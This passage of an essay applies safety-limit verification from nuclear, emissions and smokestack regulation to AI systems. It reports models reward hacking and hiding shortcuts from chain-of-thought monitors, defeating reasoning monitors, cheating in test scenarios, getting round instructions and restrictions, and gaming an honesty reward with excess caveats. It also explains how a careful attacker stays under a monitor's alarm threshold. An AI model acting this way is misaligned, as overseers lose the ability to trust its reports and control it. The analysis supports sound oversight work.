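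Pál and Makai (2002) explain the procedure behind these numbers in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*. An engineer takes the hottest run and uses its temperature as the upper edge for temperature. The engineer then sets that run aside, finds the highest oxidation among the remaining runs, and uses it as the upper edge for oxidation. A third output adds one more round. The edges form a box, which is claimed to contain at least 95% of all possible accidents on every output at once. Each edge uses up a run, so a box with more edges needs more runs. If the engineer built a box with three edges from only 59 runs, the procedure would guarantee only about 57% confidence in that claim.

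Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, started instead from the regulation, which sets a separate criterion for each output. They also showed that confidence in a two-output box depends on how the outputs are related. The box needs no more runs than a single output if temperature and oxidation are always extreme in the same accidents, and it needs the full 93 only if they never are.

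The regulation fixes the limits before anyone runs a simulation, so an engineer doesn't need a box and can mark each run as a pass if it meets every limit and a fail otherwise. This reduces three outputs to one yes-or-no result, so 59 passes in a row are enough. Martin and Nutt (2011), in *Perspectives on the application of order-statistics*, endorse this approach, which they call the "Testing Method". Nutt was a party to the dispute, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Pál and Makai's own paper describes a "sign test" that counts the runs meeting all the limits and gives the same number, 59.

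Both sides are therefore right, about different claims:

| Claim, at 95% confidence with three outputs | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Each output, taken separately, meets its fixed limit in at least 95% of accidents | 59, all within the limits |
| At least 95% of accidents meet all three fixed limits at once | 59, all within the limits |
| At least 95% of accidents fall inside a box built from the results | 124 |

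The box gives more information, since it could show a regulator that temperatures stay below 1,900°F, whereas the 59 passes show only that they stay below 2,200°F. It also protects against limits chosen after seeing the data. A company that looks at its 59 results and then announces limits just above the highest ones is building a box and should do 124 runs.

The claims in the first two rows differ once the rule allows failures. In an example from Pál and Makai with 100 runs and two outputs, each output exceeded its limit twice, always in different runs. Taken separately, each output met its limit in at least 93.8% of cases, with 95% confidence. But four runs failed in total, so the bound for meeting both limits at once was 91.1%. In a second example, the outputs were more closely related. One output failed once and the other twice, but only two runs failed in total, so the joint bound was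 93.8%. For a rule that must hold on all parameters, the tester should count the runs that fail on any of them.

### Proving compliance and proving a violation

In 1982, the statistician Roger Berger described the general principle behind the first row of the table. In an intersection-union test, the tester starts by assuming that at least one parameter is over its limit, and declares the system compliant only if every parameter passes its own test at 95% confidence.

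Suppose a system is declared compliant only if it passes ten tests, one for each parameter, and each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a parameter that is over its limit. The chance of wrongly declaring the system compliant is then also at most 5%. A noncompliant system has at least one parameter over its limit, and it can't pass all ten tests more often than that parameter passes its own. The chances of error therefore don't add up across tests, and the 5% bound holds however many parameters there are and however they are related.

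The developer bears the burden of this protection, because a compliant system with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing them all. The developer can improve those odds with more testing or a better system.

The arithmetic is different for an inspector who wants to prove a violation. Suppose the inspector runs ten independent tests on a system that only just meets all its limits, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a breach. The inspector then has a 40% chance of finding at least one false violation. To keep the total at 5%, the inspector could demand stronger evidence on each parameter, allowing only a 0.5% chance of error. So a law needs to specify who has to prove what before anyone can say how many tests are enough.

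AI testers are at a disadvantage compared with nuclear engineers, who can get both a temperature and an oxidation level from a single simulated accident. A test for leaks of personal data doesn't measure whether the model helps with weapons, so each kind of failure needs its own tests. Showing that ten kinds of failure each occur at most 1% of the time would take about 300 tests without a failure for each kind, or 3,000 in total.

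### A score for the worst moment

An accident unfolds over time, and the cladding limit applies to the peak temperature, so the simulation already reduces each run to its worst moment. Engineers who check control software do the same for several parameters at once. They write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how measurements change over time, and calculate a score for how well a system met them. For the rule "always, and on all parameters", with upper limits, the score can be:

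the smallest value of 1 − x<sub>i</sub>(t)/c<sub>i</sub>, over every time t and every parameter i

For "always", the score is the lowest value over time, and for "and", it is the lowest across the parameters. A score of 0.2 means that every parameter stayed at least 20% inside its limit throughout. A negative score means that some limit was broken at least once. The invented AI system in the opening section, which gave 16 dangerous answers per 1,000 on day 3 against a limit of 10, would score −0.6 for the week. The smaller overrun on day 4 wouldn't affect the score.

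The score also provides a compromise in the nuclear dispute. Since each run has one score, Wilks's formula needs only 59 runs. If the lowest score is 0.08, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of accidents keep every parameter at least 8% inside its limit at every moment. This is less detailed than a box, but it still gives a margin and takes less than half as many runs. The engineer has to decide how to scale the parameters before seeing the results.

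A worst-case score is also the same whether a system was over its limit for a minute or a month. It is sensitive to measurement error too, because the lowest of thousands of readings is likely to be one that error made too low.

### Checking again and again

A limit that applies at all times is likely to be checked repeatedly, and each check is another chance to be wrong. Suppose a system is exactly at its limit, and the developer tests a fresh batch of requests every month, with a 5% chance each time of wrongly passing the system. Over 12 months, the system has a 46% chance of passing at least once. If the developer adds each batch to the earlier ones, the checks overlap and the chance of error grows more slowly, but it keeps growing. A developer that could stop testing as soon as the system passed would therefore eventually get a pass.

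A rule that allows no failures is an exception. The developer can check the results as often as it likes, because a single failure permanently rules out the claim. But the developer must not start a new record after a failure.

For other cases, statisticians have developed the confidence sequence, a series of bounds with at least a 95% chance that all of them are right. It remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop, whereas an ordinary 95% bound has a 95% chance of being right at one moment chosen in advance.

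A simple version divides the permitted 5% of error among the checks. The jth check gets 6/(π²j²) of that 5%, or 3.04% for the first check, 0.76% for the second and 0.34% for the third. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many checks there are. The table applies this to an invented system that fails 4 tests in every 1,000. The developer checks the accumulated results after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tests.

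| Tests so far | Failures so far | Ordinary upper bound, per 1,000 | Confidence-sequence bound, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| 4,000 | 16 | 6.1 | 7.6 |

Allowing testing to stop at any of these checks raises the bound by 9% at the first and about 25% at the third. More refined bounds hold after every test.

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' results to predict which benchmark questions will be most informative about a new model, and stops asking questions once the evidence is strong enough. Poor predictions would waste questions but would not invalidate the resulting bounds. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model's answers to a prompt until the whole confidence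 interval for the violation rate is above or below the permitted rate. However, its printed formula makes the interval shrink slightly too fast, so the guarantee fails for some rates if sampling goes on long enough. An auditor would need to check such details before relying on a developer's "anytime" bound.

According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), nobody had used these methods to judge evidence in AI governance as of April 2026.

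### An alarm that can run all day

A related method can watch a live system. It works like a series of bets against the system's compliance. Suppose the limit is again 10 failures per 1,000 dangerous requests. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. Each time the system refuses a dangerous request, the monitor multiplies the stake by 0.97, and each time the system complies, it multiplies the stake by 4. (The exact factors are 0.96/0.99 and 0.04/0.01, which compare a failure rate of 4% with the permitted 1%.)

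If each request has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, the stake doesn't grow on average, because 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 0.97 is about 1. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The monitor can therefore check the stake after every request and sound the alarm at 20, and the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%. Three dangerous answers within the first 40 requests would set off the alarm.

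During the hour without a filter, the system complied with 200 requests per 1,000, which would set off a newly started alarm in about two minutes. An alarm that had been running for a month would be much slower, because the stake shrinks by an average of 2.5% per request while the system performs well. After a month at 500 requests an hour, the stake would be so small that it would take about three days without the filter to recover.

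The monitor could instead start a new stake every hour. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, it would divide that 5% among the hours in the same way as among the checks above. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) uses the same division when it resets a monitor partway through a long text. By the 720th hour, the alarm would sound only when the stake reached about 17 million, but the stake quadruples with every dangerous answer, so the missing filter would set off the alarm in about eight minutes.

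*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar working alarm called E-valuator. A second model scores each step of a language model's work, and the monitor compares how likely those scores would be in a successful attempt and in a failed one. If the ratio passes a set level, it sounds the alarm. The method guarantees a limit only on false alarms, and the guarantee is exact only if the distribution of scores in both cases is known. In practice, the monitor has to estimate these distributions from past examples, which weakens the guarantee. A monitor that never sounded the alarm would also satisfy the guarantee, so a regulator would need separate evidence that the alarm catches real failures.

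### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The 3/n rule uses only whether the system failed each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by estimating the chance that the request produces the unwanted behaviour, which it calls the "elicitation probability". A language model's answers usually have some randomness, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Researchers can estimate this probability even when it is tiny, by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

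They then put the elicitation probabilities of the ten riskiest requests in the sample on a suitable logarithmic scale, fit a line to them, and extend the line to the much larger number of requests that the model will receive in use. In their experiments, the highest elicitation probability rose in a regular way as the number of requests grew.

An invented example shows how quickly the highest failure rate can grow with the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 gets a dangerous answer once in 9 million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 once in 3,000. If the trend continued on the scale that Jones and colleagues use, the rate would be about one in 55 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and one in 7 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer that sent 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly see no failures, and would correctly report an upper bound of 0.3%. The average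 failure rate would be about one in 110,000. But a user who found the worst of 100,000 requests could repeat it and get a dangerous answer about one time in seven.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their untuned versions. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large. The method is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but not to prove that a system meets a limit of one in a million.

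The forecasts also assume, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, that future requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt to what they learn. If attackers do adapt, much of the arithmetic above becomes unreliable.

### When the tests are not independent

The 3/n rule treats each test as a fresh random draw. AI testers often produce large numbers of tests by rewording a small number of ideas. Suppose three million test requests are variations on 1,000 basic requests, with 3,000 versions of each. If the model treats all the versions of a request alike, the developer has really done 1,000 tests, and its upper bound is 0.3% instead of one in a million. If the results are only slightly related, the loss is still severe. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of tests with this formula, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation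 between them:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, three million tests provide about as much evidence as 10,000 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 3,300. A tester would learn much more from new basic requests than from more versions of the old ones. If a regulator required "three million tests" without saying how different they must be, the strength of the evidence would vary widely.

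Attackers are a harder problem because they don't choose requests at random. A tester may need millions of random requests to find one that makes the system fail. Once an attacker finds it, anyone who hears about it can use it every time. If 2% of dangerous requests used such a trick, a system with a limit of 10 failures per 1,000 would be at double its limit, even though the model hadn't changed since it passed its tests. The failure rate therefore depends on the users as well as the system, so a bound measured on last month's users may not apply to this month's.

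*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for this reason that statisticians should treat a model's outputs as a connected process that responds to its users, not as separate predictions. It recommends alarms for sudden changes after release, for example in how often a model refuses requests. The betting alarm handles dependence between requests better than the 3/n rule because it requires only that each request has at most a 1% chance of success given everything that has happened so far. When a working trick begins to spread, that condition fails and the stake starts to grow.

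The alarm would still miss a careful attacker. Suppose a system receives 12,000 dangerous requests a day and normally answers 48 of them, or 4 per 1,000. An attacker who used a trick that always works five times a day would raise the rate to about 4.4 per 1,000, far below the limit of 10 per 1,000. Even if all five answers were instructions for a weapon, no test of the failure rate, however large, would show a breach.

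## Checking limits in real use

Tests measure a system's behaviour only under test conditions. European diesel cars passed their emission tests for years while exceeding the same limits on the road, and regulators have since tried several ways to close the gap between test and road emissions.

### The laboratory and the road

A car maker needs official approval before it can sell a new model in the EU. Until 2017 the exhaust test took place in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds for just under 20 minutes. Manufacturers knew the schedule in advance. Under the Euro 6 standard, which took effect in September 2014, a diesel car could emit at most 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, down from 180 under Euro 5.

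Researchers fitted cars with portable analysers and drove them on ordinary roads. *Real-world exhaust emissions from modern diesel cars* (2014), by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, estimated that Euro 6 cars emitted seven times the NOx limit on average. The estimate came from only 15 vehicles, according to Zemo Partnership's *On-road NOx emissions exceed Euro 6 limits by 7 times*. Another ICCT analysis put the average at 4.5 times the limit for Euro 6 diesels and 4.1 times for Euro 5. Only 10% of the Euro 6 cars would have met their limit on the road, and the worst emitted 12 times the limit. Imperial College London's *Cars under new EU rules produce 4.5x more pollution on average* reports that 39 Euro 6 diesels also averaged 4.5 times the limit, ranging from one to 22 times.

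Euro 5 cars emitted about 738 mg/km on the road (4.1 times their limit of 180), and Euro 6 cars about 360 (4.5 times their limit of 80). If the two samples are comparable, the stricter limit roughly halved emissions even though cars exceeded it by a larger multiple, but the new cars still emitted twice what the old limit allowed.

A car didn't have to leave the laboratory for its results to change. *Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars* compared the official schedule of speeds with a more realistic one:

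| Main control for nitrogen oxides | Cars | Official schedule | More realistic schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recirculating exhaust gas only | 8 | 70 mg/km | 170 mg/km |
| Trap that stores nitrogen oxides | 40 | 40 mg/km | 210 mg/km |
| Catalyst with an injected fluid | 25 | 50 mg/km | 130 mg/km |

The cars with traps polluted least on the official test but most on the realistic one. A regulator that chose a model technology from the official results, as EPA does for wastewater, would have picked the worst of the three. The realistic test also started with a warm engine, which usually helps exhaust treatment, so the table may understate the difference between the tests.

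Volkswagen installed software that used one engine mode for laboratory approval tests and another on the road, as *Case C-873/19 Deutsche Umwelthilfe eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* recounts. The EPA made the deception public in September 2015.

Other manufacturers' cars also had very high emissions. ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* examined 1,400 official government tests under controlled conditions and found "extreme" emissions in about 42% of them. For most tests, "extreme" meant at least three or four times the limit, a level at which ICCT considers a prohibited device almost certain. That inference is strong but not conclusive, because EU law lets a car reduce its emission controls when necessary to protect the engine.

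The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, blames both weak test procedures and weak enforcement. It also notes that the other regulated pollutants stayed under control. A score that averaged all the pollutants could therefore have made these cars look acceptable on the road too.

### Road tests and conformity factors

The EU's main remedy was to make road driving part of the approval test. A car now carries a portable analyser on a trip of 90 to 120 minutes through a town, on country roads and on a motorway. Traffic, hills and weather differ from trip to trip, so a manufacturer can't tune the engine to a known schedule. ICCT (2016) explains that the first set of rules, from January 2016, required these measurements only for monitoring. The second set introduced a "conformity factor", a multiplier that turns the laboratory limit into a limit for the road:

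road limit = conformity factor × 80 mg/km

The first factor was 2.1, which allowed 168 mg/km. According to BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling*, the car industry had lobbied for the extra time to adapt, and the plan was to let cars exceed the limit by up to 50% after 2021. The Commission later reduced the factor to 1.43, and then to 1.1 (88 mg/km) for newer models.

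The factor combined two largely unrelated allowances, one to give manufacturers time to improve their cars and one to cover errors in the portable analysers. The second is easier to defend, but it still favours the manufacturer. Suppose the limit is 80 and an analyser can be wrong by 10% either way. A car that actually emits 80 could then produce any reading from 72 to 88. An inspector who wants to prove a violation should therefore wait for a reading above 88, while a manufacturer that has to prove compliance should need a reading of 72 or less. Europe added the margin to the limit at approval, even though the burden of proof there is on the manufacturer.

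Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court, arguing that the regulation would stop them from restricting traffic based on its emissions, according to Climate Case Chart's *Germany v Ville de Paris and Others*. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled largely in their favour, holding that the Commission had no power to loosen a limit set by the legislature. The Commission, Germany and Hungary appealed. The cities lost because the regulation did not directly concern them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022). The Court of Justice therefore never decided whether an agency that writes the test may in effect rewrite the limit. The same question is likely to arise if a legislature sets an AI limit and leaves the test to someone else.

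Road tests also have shortcomings. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, cites a Honda Civic that emitted more than 1,400 mg/km on a drive with harder acceleration and more climbing than the official test permits. It also cites a Ford Focus that emitted 119 mg/km on a valid road test and passed only because of the conformity factor. That was still about a third of the earlier Euro 6 average.

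The United States tried a "not-to-exceed" rule for heavy diesel engines. While an engine ran within a defined zone of speeds and loads, its average emissions over any period of at least 30 seconds could exceed the standard by no more than a set margin. The rule applied at all times within that zone but missed most driving, because measurement stopped whenever the engine left it. EPA found that less than a tenth of typical road data counted. For later engines, it adopted a replacement in 2022 that averages emissions over five-minute windows and covers nearly all driving.

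### Monitors that stay in place

A road test covers two hours of a car's life, which may last 15 years. Since 2021 new cars in the EU have also carried meters that record their lifetime fuel use and distance. Garages and inspectors read the meters if the owner consents, and new models approved since 29 November 2026 must send the data wirelessly. The European Environment Agency publishes the results, and its latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans.

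These meters are used to check carbon dioxide figures, which depend on fuel use. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, found that cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. Under the old laboratory test, the gap grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016. It narrowed when a more realistic test was introduced, but the meters still showed a gap of 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions from new cars fell by 28%, while estimated road emissions fell by only 15%.

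Plug-in hybrids had the largest gap between official and real-world emissions. In 2023 they emitted about five times their official value, mainly because drivers used the battery far less than the test procedure allowed for. This could happen without anyone rigging an engine, even though the test measured the car correctly.

The Commission is considering a correction that would tighten a manufacturer's emissions target as the gap between its cars' road and laboratory emissions grows. For example, if the gap rose from 18% to 19%, a target of 100 grams per kilometre would become about 99.2, which would keep the permitted road emissions the same. Manufacturers would then benefit much less from lowering emissions only in the laboratory.

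US power stations monitor the sulphur dioxide in their smokestacks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the analyser must take and record a sample at least every 15 minutes, and the plant converts the samples into hourly averages. The plant checks the analyser daily with gases of known concentration. If the error exceeds 5% of the instrument's span, its readings don't count until the plant has corrected it. Every quarter, the plant tests the analyser at three concentrations. Once or twice a year, testers compare it with a separate reference method in the stack. If it reads too low on average, the plant has to scale up its later readings.

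Even a good monitor sometimes breaks down. Under trading programmes that charge plants for each ton they emit, the plant must fill the missing hours with estimates, and these become harsher as its record gets worse:

| Share of operating hours with valid data | Length of the gap | Estimate for each missing hour of sulphur dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
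| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | The same average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | The same average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest of the last 720 valid hours |
| Under 80% | Any | The highest concentration the plant could plausibly emit |

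This gives the plant a reason to repair the monitor quickly. A plant with a scrubber may use the mildest estimates only if other records show that the scrubber was working, because those estimates could hide a scrubber failure that happened at the same time as the monitor's.

The same idea would suit an AI limit. Suppose a developer loses its safety logs for three days out of 30. Its system normally complies with 4 in 1,000 dangerous requests, but would comply with 200 without its filter. If the developer filled the gap with its usual rate, it would report 4 per 1,000 for the month. If it had to assume that the filter was off for those three days, it would report 23.6 and exceed a limit of 10. It could avoid the higher estimate by keeping a second record showing that the filter was running.

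### What changes after an AI test

An AI system may change more after approval than a car's engine does. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, the prompts it receives, the tools it can use and the other systems around it. Some of these are outside the developer's control.

| Change | Example | What present practice catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
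| Model update | Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon | Major new models, which developers test before release | Small updates that add up |
| New tools | A customer connects a model to its own databases and payment system | Tools that the developer supplies and tests | Combinations that only the customer knows about |
| Longer tasks | Google raised the output limit from 64,000 tokens to one million with Argon | Misbehaviour that live monitors recognise | Behaviour that appears only after many hours |
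| New users | Vetted cyber defenders receive Argon without its cyber guardrails | Known patterns of misuse, and accounts that fail checks | Patient attackers and stolen accounts |
| Altered open-weight copies | Someone downloads a model and removes its safety training | Very little after the download | Almost everything |

Developers' retest rules mostly cover large changes. If each of ten updates raised the rate of dangerous answers by 8%, none would trigger a rule requiring a retest after a 10% increase, but together they would more than double the rate. A rule should therefore compare each new version with the last fully tested one, not with the version just before it.

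Large updates can also make a safety review outdated. In *AI #192*, the blogger TheZvi wrote that the announcement of Carbon largely invalidated his review of Argon's safety documents, although he could still use the review as a starting point for examining the newer model.

Google presented Argon's larger output limit as an advance for long, complex work, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. Longer tasks also give a model more chances to go wrong. TheZvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* recounts how OpenAI reported in July 2026 that an internal model designed to work on its own for long periods would get round its instructions and restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI took the model offline to build new safeguards. Internal use revealed this behavior before the public had access to the model, but only after OpenAI's own systems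 had been exposed to the behavior.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case. A developer that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, suspend accounts, update safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain explain that the developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 using less than $200 of computing. A test of the original model is therefore little evidence of how altered copies behave. Attackers have also removed safety training from a closed model through its developer's customisation service, but the developer can detect that change and revoke access.

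Before an open-weight model is released, Toh and Jain would test whether its safeguards survive deliberate retraining. This is the right test, though it can't cover every method invented later. For an open-weight model, a limit has to hold with the safeguards removed, because nobody can restore them afterwards.

### What developers monitor and publish

For hosted models, live monitoring can catch some of what the tests missed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers monitoring after launch, account enforcement and the control of Google's own agents. According to TheZvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the system uses automatic classifiers to check for misuse, probes to examine the model's internal activity, and other monitors to read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). Google can act against accounts that show signs of deliberate misuse, and monitors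 of the model's reasoning and actions can alert a dedicated response team.

TheZvi complains that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets, and that he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. A description of the monitors is useful, but it isn't a record of how they performed over time. To check a limit, an outsider would need to know how much of the traffic the monitors covered, how many hours they were down, how often they missed known examples, and how many dangerous answers got through.

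Other companies disclose different details about how they check limits in real use. OpenAI described real-time classifiers and account enforcement for GPT-5, according to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute. At that time, xAI monitored public use of its Grok model on the social network X, while the institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filter. Smokestack operators have to record this kind of fact routinely. In autumn 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord in which they promised stronger internal monitoring and detection.

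Even models with excellent test results need monitoring in real use. The security company Gray Swan gave AI agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Gray Swan warned that agents meet such chances many times a day. With 50 chances a day, an agent would cheat about twice in five days at the lower rate and twice a day at the higher one. Ordinary work may offer fewer chances to cheat than the scenarios did, and only monitoring can show how many. Newer models are better at telling tests from real use, so good test results may overstate how well they behave in real use.

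Monitors need calibration too. A developer could send its monitors known dangerous examples every day, much as a power station sends known gases through its analysers, and publish the share they caught. It would also have to test the human reviewers. When Anthropic checked its training environments in spring 2026, it found faults in more than 10% of them and learned that reviewers had dismissed some real problems as false alarms, according to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026).

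### The penalty that hid the evidence

Google calls monitoring a model's written reasoning one of its most effective techniques. The reasoning is a surrogate parameter because developers read it to find out what the model is trying to do. In October 2026, Google showed how easily training can make it unreliable for this purpose.

AI developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model sometimes earns the reward through a shortcut. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers without solving the problem. Developers call this reward hacking and try to discourage it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report that analyses a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty therefore discouraged the model from writing about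 shortcuts as well as from taking them.

During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and hiding more of them.

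Google also ran a comparable test in which the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence about shortcuts, though it doesn't show that the pressure caused the 26% increase in shortcuts. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

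Anthropic had a similar problem with a reward for honesty. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, the model began adding excessive warnings and caveats because they raised its score. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environment. The number of caveats had been a reasonable sign of honesty only until the model was rewarded for adding them.

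A power station can safely use its smokestack readings to adjust its burners, because the readings depend on the gas and the burners can't alter the analyser. But training an AI model can change both its behaviour and what it writes about that behaviour, and the model may learn to stop mentioning bad behaviour more easily than it learns to stop the behaviour itself. Google therefore avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It can still use their findings to repair faulty training environments, which removes the opportunity for a shortcut without rewarding the model for hiding it.

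A developer could create the same pressure to avoid monitors without any penalty in training. If it trained ten versions of a model and released the one with the fewest alarms, it might select the version that was best at avoiding its monitors. A regulator that fined developers for each alarm would encourage this. The regulator would do better to enforce the limit with a measurement that the developer hadn't used in training or selection, such as an inspection of finished work.

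Developers can also measure how well a model can disguise its reasoning. Since March 2026, OpenAI has reported in its system cards how often a model can follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time in reasoning of 10,000 characters, while other models ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%. A low score is good because it suggests the model would struggle to mislead a monitor.

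Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a very high score, but nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. TheZvi reads the Argon report as showing that the newer model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but does worse on hard tasks when it tries to do so. A developer that relies on these monitors should therefore repeat the check for every new model, and if a model fails the check, the developer shouldn't count the absence of alarms as evidence of compliance.

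## What must happen when a limit is breached

It is easier to agree how fast to respond to a breach, and when to restart, before a breach happens. US nuclear plants have some of the most detailed rules for this. Each reactor's operating licence contains "technical specifications", which list the limits operators must keep to, what they must do if they break one, and how long they have to do it.

### Limits, trips, conditions and tests

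The Code of Federal Regulations requires plants to derive these specifications from their safety analysis, a study of the accidents that could happen. For example, according to a training chapter from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, if the analysis assumes that the pressure of the cooling water never exceeds 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), that is the limit. Nobody has shown that a reactor slightly above that pressure is safe, though it isn't necessarily about to fail.

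A nuclear plant's strictest rules are its safety limits, which protect the physical barriers between the fuel and the outside world. Salem Study System's *TS 2.0 — Safety Limits and LSSS*, a set of unofficial study notes on a real plant, gives a pressure limit of 2,735 psig. If the pressure exceeds this limit while the reactor is running, operators have one hour to lower it and stop the chain reaction. If the reactor is already shut down, they have only five minutes to lower the pressure, because the steel may be colder and more brittle. Lochbaum (2013) explains in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* that a plant that exceeds a safety limit can't restart its reactor without formal authorisation from the NRC.

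An automatic trip should shut the reactor down before its pressure reaches the limit. Reactors of this type normally run at about 2,235 psig and typically trip at about 2,385 psig, 350 psi below the limit. The regulation requires the trip to act early enough to correct the problem before the reactor exceeds the limit, so the gap has to cover instrument error and any further rise in pressure after the trip.

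A "limiting condition for operation" is a rule about equipment, such as a requirement that two emergency pumps be in working order whenever the reactor is running. If one breaks, nothing dangerous has happened yet, but the plant has lost its backup. Surveillance tests check the equipment at fixed intervals because an emergency pump may stand idle for years, and nobody would otherwise notice a failure. Operators may extend a test interval by 25%. Anthropic once finished a three-month evaluation three days late, which would have been on time under that rule.

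Salem's other safety limit covers power, pressure and temperature together. Operators can run the reactor hotter at a higher pressure, because pressure keeps the water from boiling. One parameter can therefore offset another, but the physics of the fuel determines by how much, whereas people choose the weights in a weighted score.

### Seventy-two hours to repair a pump

The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* is the template for operating rules at one common type of reactor. It requires two working "trains" of emergency cooling, each a separate set of pumps, pipes and valves that could cool the fuel on its own after an accident. Suppose a pump in one train delivers too little pressure in a routine test. The operators declare the train inoperable and then have a limited time to restore it.

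| Time since discovery | What the operators must have done |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | Repaired the train, or begun to shut down |
| 78 hours | Reached hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped and the water still at 350°F or more |
| 84 hours | Reached hot shutdown, with the water below 350°F |

In hot shutdown, only one working train is required. If the other train also fails while the reactor is running, the 72 hours no longer apply. The operators must begin preparing to shut down within an hour and reach hot standby within seven hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown (200°F or less) within 37.

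A 1980 letter from the NRC explains that these rules require all redundant equipment to work so that the plant can survive an accident even if any one component fails. The time allowed for repairs briefly relaxes this requirement. During that time, the plant can survive an accident or the loss of the second train, but not both.

Running with one train for 71 hours is therefore not a violation, but running for 100 hours without beginning to shut down is. The rule that holds at all times has three alternatives:

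at every moment, both trains work, or the repair time has not run out, or the plant is shutting down on schedule

This makes a strict rule practical because regulators have already specified what operators must do about a broken pump, so they don't need to excuse it afterwards, as they do with an exceedance under an affirmative defence. The weakness is that the 72 hours start only when the operators discover the fault. If the pump broke the day after its last three-monthly test, the plant could have been without a backup for almost three months by then.

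The required action can also be smaller than a full shutdown. When some uranium enrichment plants don't meet a limiting condition, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to shut down only the affected part of the operation, or to follow permitted remedial steps, until it meets the condition again. The Code's newer reactor rules, in Part 53, keep both operating limits and limiting conditions.

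### Longer repair times

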